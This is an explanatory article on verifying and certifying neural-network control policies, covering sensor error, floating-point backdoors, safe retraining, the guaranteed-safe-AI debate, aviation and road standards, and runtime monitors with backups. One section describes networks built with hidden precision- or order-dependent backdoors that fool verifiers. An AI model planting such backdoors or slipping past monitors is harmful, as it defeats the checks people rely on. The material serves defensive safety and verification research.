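If a specification requires a spacecraft to dock but omits the speed limit, a proof that a network meets the specification does not rule out speeding. One network in Mandal and colleagues' experiments obeyed the speed limit in only 5% of runs.

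Engineers can reduce the risk by listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. If the machine may enter only positions that an inspector has cleared, the rule excludes even hazards that nobody listed, as long as they were there during the inspection. However, the machine must also avoid harmless positions that nobody has inspected.

### The sensors

Verifiers usually assume that sensor error stays within a bounded set, as in the earlier check of the robot facing an obstacle. The two-neuron machine tolerates large errors of this kind. To stay within 4.9 of its target, it needs a push of 0.98 when it is 4.9 away, and the network pushes that hard for any reading of 1.96 or more. The machine therefore stays within 4.9 as long as no reading is off by more than 2.94. But it may no longer reach the target. With errors of at most 0.1, the proof shows only that it eventually stays within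 about 0.17 of the target.

Camera errors can be large. If the vision software loses track of the machine at 4.9 and reports 0 for a single step, the network does not push. The machine moves to 5.88, and a crash is unavoidable. Enlarging the error bound to 4.9 would include this case, but then no policy could pass, because a reading of 0 could mean 4.9 or −4.9, and these positions need pushes in opposite directions.

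The usual remedy is a second sensor. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if two components each fail with a probability of at most 1/n, and their failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of at most 1/n². Under that assumption, a camera and a radar that each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 readings would both miss it once in a million. At ten readings per second, that is still a 3.5% chance of a joint miss per hour. Heavy rain can also degrade both sensors at once, so the engineer has to measure how often they fail together, and the guarantee then depends partly on that statistical estimate.

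### The deployed arithmetic

Computers round most results, so the order of a calculation can change its outcome. In single precision, which stores about seven significant digits, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0, because the computer rounds away the 1. The result is 1 in double precision, or if the computer subtracts the two large numbers first.

A safety margin can absorb ordinary rounding errors. If the machine sits at exactly 5 and a rounding error moves it outwards by a billionth, the gap between it and 5 grows by 20% per step and the machine crashes 120 steps later. At 4.9 the same error is harmless, because the distance falls by 0.02 in one step.

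Deliberate attacks are harder to guard against. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They attributed the errors to verifiers that model floating-point rounding inaccurately.

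*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can account for its own rounding and still be wrong about the network in use. Such a verifier correctly bounds the ideal network, which calculates with exact numbers, but the network in use rounds its results and is therefore a different function. To exploit the difference, the researchers added neurons that compute sums like the one above. The results depend on the precision or order of the calculation, so these neurons can make the network switch to wrong answers under a chosen precision or order.

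One of their networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision but 0.11% in single precision. Another network's accuracy depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor with the software library PyTorch, it classified 0.11% of digits correctly when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at once.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. Every verifier missed the backdoor that depends on precision. Of the three backdoors that depend on order, all the verifiers detected the easiest and missed the hardest. The hardest never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

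These attacks require someone to design the network's weights, so they matter most to a buyer who receives a policy from an untrusted vendor. The best defence is to fix the hardware, the precision and the order of every operation, and to make the verifier follow the same order. Interval bounds then cover the real output. However, the designer can no longer use parallel calculations whose order varies, and needs a new proof whenever a hardware or software change alters the arithmetic. An alternative is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues did not build a verifier for deployed networks, and they suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard in general.

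### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers also have ordinary programming errors. These are difficult to notice on hard problems, because if no tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether one exists. *SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by training 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. If a verifier reports that a property holds despite a planted counterexample, the verifier is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of this kind for the 2025 verification competition.

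The competition's rules had a related flaw. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool's proof of a property and another's refutation of it could both count as correct. Under the new rule, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses it by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise a tool that claims a proof. They acknowledge that the reference calculation is also rounded, so borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

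ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, checks for its own errors by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the outputs lie within the bounds it computed. For example, if a verifier computes that the machine's push is always between −1 and −0.5 for x from 1 to 3, a single output of −0.4 in that range reveals a bug. Passing the check doesn't prove that the bounds are correct, because other inputs could still violate them.

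### Updates after certification

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. After an update, the engineer can verify the network again or keep a shield running. The engineer can also certify a range of weights in advance and keep every update inside it.

For example, if w replaces the weight 0.5 in both neurons of the two-neuron policy, the push is w times the distance, up to a strength of 1. At a distance of 4.9 the machine needs a push of 0.98, so it stays within 4.9 for every w of at least 0.2. An engineer could certify all values from 0.2 to 0.8. If later training moved w to 0.9, the program would set it back to 0.8, and the proof would still apply.

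Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, do this for networks that choose among a finite number of actions:

1. List every state in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, and mark the safe actions there.
2. Use interval bounds to find a large box of weights around the current ones, within which the network always prefers a safe action.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient method, and after each update move any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

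Step 2 needs a condition that a program can optimise. If a state has M safe actions, the network must give them a total probability above M/(M + 1). With two safe actions, for example, the total must exceed two thirds. At least one of them then has a probability above one third, while all unsafe actions together have less than one third. The most probable action is therefore safe. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the box may exclude some safe weights.

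Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with holes in the ice. They trained a policy on one map, retrained it on another and then checked it on the first again. The table gives averages over ten training runs on the four-by-four map. Elastic weight consolidation is a standard method that penalises changes to important weights.

| Retraining method | Old map: critical states with a safe choice | Old map: safe runs | New map: success |
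|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SafeAdapt guarantees safety only on the old task. It does not prove that the policy avoids the holes on the new map, and the box may not contain a policy that performs well there. On the largest map, eight by eight, performance on the new task fell modestly. The method also requires a finite list of states and a policy that always takes its most probable action.

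The labels are based only on the next step, which would be a problem for the two-neuron machine. At a distance of 6, a full push towards the target counts as safe because the next distance is 6.2, although the crash is already unavoidable. Anisimov and colleagues suggest that future work could derive the labels from a shield, which would address this.

### Memory, teams and transformers

Most of the proofs described so far concern small networks that react only to the current state, but many newer policies also use memory. A recurrent network stores a hidden state, a list of numbers it updates at every step, to infer what its sensors do not measure directly. For example, a recurrent policy for the machine might estimate the growth factor from past readings and adjust its push.

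Verifying such a policy requires determining which hidden states can occur. If the verification program allows an estimated growth factor of 0.5, it may report a danger because the policy hardly pushes at 4.9, although no real sequence of readings produces that estimate. If it excludes states that can occur, it may miss a real failure. Marzari and colleagues write that existing methods either reduce the memory to a finite number of states or assume known dynamics, and both can scale poorly. Even if the possible hidden states were known, finding all the unsafe ones would be at least as hard as finding all unsafe inputs for a network without memory, which is #P-hard.

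The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Verifying each agent separately takes much less computation, but it is unclear when this is enough to show that the team is safe. For example, two robots may each follow the rule "enter the doorway only if it is empty" and still collide because both enter at the same moment.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because their attention mechanism, which weighs parts of the input against each other, is not piecewise linear, and because the input can be a history of varying length. α,β-CROWN can compute bounds for transformers, so it can check single decisions. According to Marzari and colleagues, however, current approximations neither scale well nor capture the role of the history faithfully.

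Robot foundation models, large networks meant to perform many tasks, combine these problems. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes such robots viable as household or medical assistants also makes it harder to be confident in them. A safety filter could still limit the robot's speed or force, but it needs an accurate state estimate and a dynamics model. A rule such as "do not damage anything in the kitchen" is also much harder to specify than a speed limit.

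### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend such guarantees to general AI systems. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Reluplex co-author Clark Barrett. Each system would have a world model that describes how its outputs affect the world, a safety specification written in terms of that model, and a verifier. The verifier would supply a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or at least an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation.

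The argument for the proposal starts with the limits of testing. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Engineering theory has made other technologies much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Published objections are mainly about whether anyone can build the three components for general AI.

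**The world model.** In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers proved that certain internal bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave a failure rate of about 40%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

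Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it may give only an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature. This is over-approximation, as in the proof for growth factors from 1.2 to 1.3.

The hardest case is a machine that makes DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas in 2022 researchers managed to simulate 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell. Ammann proposes checking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, because if none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. This makes the problem far smaller, but the check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it depends on having listed every route to harm. It would miss one that Dickson mentions,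 in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert the sequence directly into human DNA.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system should meet the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula is correct, but a strong guarantee over many steps requires a very reliable model. With an error probability of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error probability of about 0.001% per step.

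Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it isn't evidence that they are true.

A safety specification has to define "harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is vague and depends on context. Engineers can often measure something related instead, but a system that optimises strongly for the substitute may satisfy it while still causing harm. More capable systems need more accurate specifications. Dickson adds that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context, so the content of a chatbot's answer alone does not determine whether it misinforms.

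Ammann responds that engineers would specify only which states are unacceptable in a particular application, not everything people value. In some designs, the verifier only has to show that a simple backup controller, much like the backup policy in PS2-RL, can still recover. AI tools could search for gaps in the specification, and people could inspect it. This approach works for a power grid with known limits on voltage and load. Ammann agrees that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on how individual people act.

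Hatfield-Dodds considers even a small model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify, and the largest network in the 2025 verification competition was much smaller. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, responds in a comment on Ammann's essay that nobody needs to verify the large network. The network would submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a simple gatekeeper would check the proof. For example, a DNA machine's gatekeeper could allow only sequences on a list that a biosafety board had approved.

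The gatekeeper avoids the problem of size for the same reason that a shield does, but it still has to control every path to the machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden faults or altered circuits. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection.

Much of the disagreement is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software, and does not present it as a complete solution to the risks of AI. A critic who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted replied that advocates cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are important, but cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that they are feasible. The critic asked for a demonstration project. Success on a power grid would be valuable, but it would not show that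 a comparable guarantee is possible for a general assistant.

### What AI-written proofs change

Writing proofs used to be one of the most laborious parts of formal verification. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found.

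People can rely on a proof written by an AI without trusting the AI. Martin Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI can make mistakes and try again.

Using AI to write proofs helps most with the software around a policy. An AI could prove that a safety filter's code does what its designer intended, or that a verifier computes correct bounds. It could redo a proof after the network is updated or the hardware changes, which would make fixed arithmetic easier to maintain. It could also propose barrier or Lyapunov functions, since a sound checker would reject any wrong ones. Verifying large networks remains NP-hard in the worst case, so some true claims may still have no proof short enough to find or check.

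The software libraries had two advantages for verification that a robot lacks. Programmers already have precise rules for what each instruction does, so the model of the environment is close to exact as long as the hardware works. "The program never makes a memory error" is also a standard requirement that applies to many programs. Dickson expected AI to help with proving but saw much less evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification, where most of the difficulty lies.

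AI can help there too, by suggesting hazards or fitting models to data, but a proof checker cannot test the results against the world. It would accept a proof that the two-neuron machine is safe when started from 4.9, assuming a growth factor of 1.2, but only measurements can show whether the real factor is 1.3.

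## What certifying authorities ask for

A proof checker can accept a proof about the two-neuron machine, but permission to put the machine into service comes from certification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) defines certification as a procedure in which a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. A mathematical certificate, such as the function V = x² for the machine, is at most one piece of evidence in this procedure, and most certified aircraft software has no such certificate. The authority would also want to know why the model's growth factor is 1.2, what happens when the sensor fails, and who may change the software later.

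### How aviation approves conventional software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Engineers first assess the worst effect that a function's failure could have. That effect determines the software's assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Objectives |
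|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | No calculation required | 26 |

The rates apply to the aircraft's function as a whole. For the software itself, developers show that they worked with enough discipline to catch their mistakes instead of calculating a failure rate, since no practical amount of testing could demonstrate a rate of one in a billion. They derive software requirements from each system requirement and write code from those, and each line of code must trace back to a requirement. They then write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

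A hand-written controller for the machine fits this scheme easily. A programmer implements the requirement "push with full strength from any distance above 2" as a line of code that sets u to −1 when x is above 2, then tests it with values of x on either side of 2.

Authorities also accept proofs as evidence. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if the method is sound and the developer justifies its assumptions. The developer must still run some tests on the real hardware. Before DO-333, Airbus used proofs in place of unit tests for part of the A380's software.

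### Why a learned policy fits badly

In the two-neuron network, the weight 0.5 influences the action at almost every distance, but no requirement calls for that value. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this breaks the usual link between requirements and implementation. Test coverage doesn't help either, because a single test can exercise every neuron. A run from x = 3 activates both neurons and succeeds, but the machine still crashes from x = 5.1.

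Reinforcement learning has a further difficulty, because a reward only scores what happened and doesn't supply a correct action for each state. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six properties of a trained model that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants applicants to address. The first is precision, meaning how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data. Networks that imitate an existing algorithm or table, such as those of ACAS Xu, can meet such a requirement because the original supplies the expected outputs.

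Another property on the FAA's list is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input does. A verifier can prove that the machine's push never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of distance. But this bound holds at both 4.9 and 5.1, so it doesn't show whether the crash will happen.

A formal specification could fill part of the gap. A requirement such as "the distance never exceeds 8" can be stated without listing the correct actions, and a proof connects it to the network and dynamics model as a whole rather than to individual weights. An authority would still have to accept this connection in place of the usual one.

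### Aviation guidance in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general guidance before it approves many products, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual products. Neither has a finished standard for reinforcement learning.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Postponed |
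| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, published June 2026 | Included |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, published November 2025 | To be added later |
| Joint standard ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Excluded from the first issue |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024, without detailed rules | Case by case |

In Issue 02, EASA introduces "learning assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process until the model meets its requirements and copes with new data. One objective asks for quantified bounds on how well the model generalises, which test runs and PAC-Bayes theory can provide. EASA says current technology may not meet some of its objectives. At first, it will therefore accept no learned components at level A or B, and will accept those from unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D.

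EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03, a draft that was open for comment until 12 August and also covers systems that operate with no person present. EASA has also proposed rules in response to the EU's AI Act, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover only supervised and unsupervised learning for now. Comments on the rules closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

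The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the joint standard. According to their slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised models that no longer change after training, up to level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with a separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require due by 30 June 2027.

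The FAA's roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The first approvals will be for learned AI. A policy that has finished its reinforcement learning counts as learned AI, so the distinction alone doesn't exclude it. Applicants will have to show that the system's decisions trace to requirements, and they settle new questions with the FAA separately for each product.

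Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and its function is level D. Collins supplied test results and descriptions of the network's design, training data and conditions of use. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough, and did not relax the requirements even though the network was only part of a larger system.

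Formal methods are a modest part of what certifying authorities ask for. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, regulators are exploring formal analysis of networks and runtime monitors as acceptable evidence. The slides on the joint standard describe a performance-based approach, with thresholds and accepted errors, and don't mention formal methods. The FAA worries that the standard concentrates too much on how developers work and not enough on the finished model. A proof about the finished network would address that concern if the FAA accepted the proof's assumptions.

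Machine-learning products that don't control anything are closer to approval. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA reported that PilotEye, which alerts pilots to gliders, birds and parachutes, was going through certification with both agencies.

### Standards for road vehicles

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. No authority approves a car's design before sale, but the regulator can act later, for example through recalls like Waymo's. European authorities approve vehicle types in advance. In both places, manufacturers rely on international standards to organise their evidence.

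ISO 26262, the older of the two main road-vehicle safety standards, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It recommends formal verification of software at its two highest risk levels but doesn't require it. Tambon and colleagues point out that the standard makes no special provision for machine learning.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as the machine's crash in 5.1, where the sensor, motor and network all work as designed. The standard therefore suits learned policies better. Tambon and colleagues reviewed an early version and found that it had no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO replaced that version with a full standard in 2022. In December 2024, it also published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

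UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that connects each safety claim to its evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for writing such arguments, to reinforcement learning. The paper's example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. A proof can support one claim in such an argument, while measurements support the claim that the dynamics model is accurate.

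### Runtime assurance

A developer can also leave the network unverified and instead provide evidence that a monitor and a backup controller will keep the system safe. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A simple monitor checks the system's state and switches to a simple backup controller before the system leaves the region from which the backup can recover. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017, describes this arrangement for aircraft under the name runtime assurance.

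The safety argument then depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup. These are small conventional programs, so engineers can trace their requirements and prove their properties. As with shields and safety filters, the developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Shields and filters check each proposed action, whereas a basic Simplex monitor checks only the state.

For the two-neuron machine, the backup could be a full push towards the target, which prevents a crash from any distance up to 5. The monitor has to switch to the backup at a shorter distance, because the unverified policy might push the wrong way. One full push outwards from 3.33 takes the machine to 5, so the policy may act only up to 3.33.

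In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) describe a backup controller that takes over when an aircraft must act at once to avoid a collision. They built it from formally verified safety conditions. They were also applying the approach to a watchdog that keeps experimental autonomous aircraft inside a test range.

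It is less clear how much a guard would relax the requirements for the network itself. In Issue 02, EASA devotes a separate part of its framework to the risks that remain when nobody can fully explain how a network works, and a monitor with a backup is a natural way to address them. But EASA doesn't allow lower assurance levels for items within a learned component. Bezzecchi and colleagues take this to mean that a network must meet the full requirements of its assigned level even when it is only part of a larger system.

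### Learned controllers in flight

Learned controllers have already flown a fighter aircraft, with safety pilots on board who could take control at any time. The aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. Agents built with machine learning began to fly it in December 2022, in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when one agent fought a simulated dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take control during the dogfights.

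The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. A proof about one version of an agent would no longer have applied after the next update, but the safety pilots could guard against failures in every version.

Saab and the defence company Helsing tested an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board here too.

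Neither DARPA nor Saab attributed the safety of these flights to a formal proof of the agent. The flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter under close supervision. But there were too few of them to establish a low failure rate, and an uncrewed aircraft can't carry a safety pilot.

### Is a guard enough?

A guard has to act in time. Suppose the switch to the machine's backup takes one step, during which the policy can make another wrong push. The monitor must then react at a much smaller distance:

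| Delay before the backup acts | Largest distance at which the policy may act |
|---|---|
| None | 3.33 |
| 1 step | 1.94 |
| 2 steps | 0.79 |
| 3 steps | No safe distance |

With a delay of three steps, the policy could make four wrong pushes in a row, moving the machine from 0 to 5.37. Human backups also have delays. DARPA reported that the aircraft in the X-62A dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two aircraft closing at that speed would cover the distance in just over a second.

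The backup must also have a safe option. A car can often stop, though stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land. A backup designed only to keep an aircraft inside a test range could turn it into the path of another aircraft near the boundary. The backup's proof therefore has to cover every situation in which it might take over, including equipment failures and changes such as a heavier load. If the monitor uses the same camera as the policy, one false reading can cause errors in both.

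Switching earlier gives the backup more room, but it causes more false alarms. If a monitor checks the state ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, it will raise one every 28 hours. If the policy makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, there are 360 false alarms for each real one. Every unnecessary takeover interrupts the task and may create a risk of its own. Since 2014, the US Air Force's F-16s have had an automatic system that takes over from a human pilot to prevent a crash into the ground. Its designers ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding the collision, so the system waits until the last moment to take over.

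The two controllers can also work against each other. Suppose the machine has to stay at a distance of 4, which is safe and needs a steady push of 0.8. The monitor switches at 3.33, so the backup pushes the machine back to 3.8, then 3.56, then 3.27. The policy then regains control and returns it to 4, and the cycle repeats. The machine never crashes, but it spends only one step in four at 4. A monitor that also checked the proposed action would let the policy hold the machine there.

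Because of such conflicts, Kouskoulas and colleagues also began to verify networks directly. They consider this too difficult for neural networks in general, so they worked with small ones. In one demonstration, they narrowed the inputs they had to check, then verified a network that had learned to avoid aircraft collisions.
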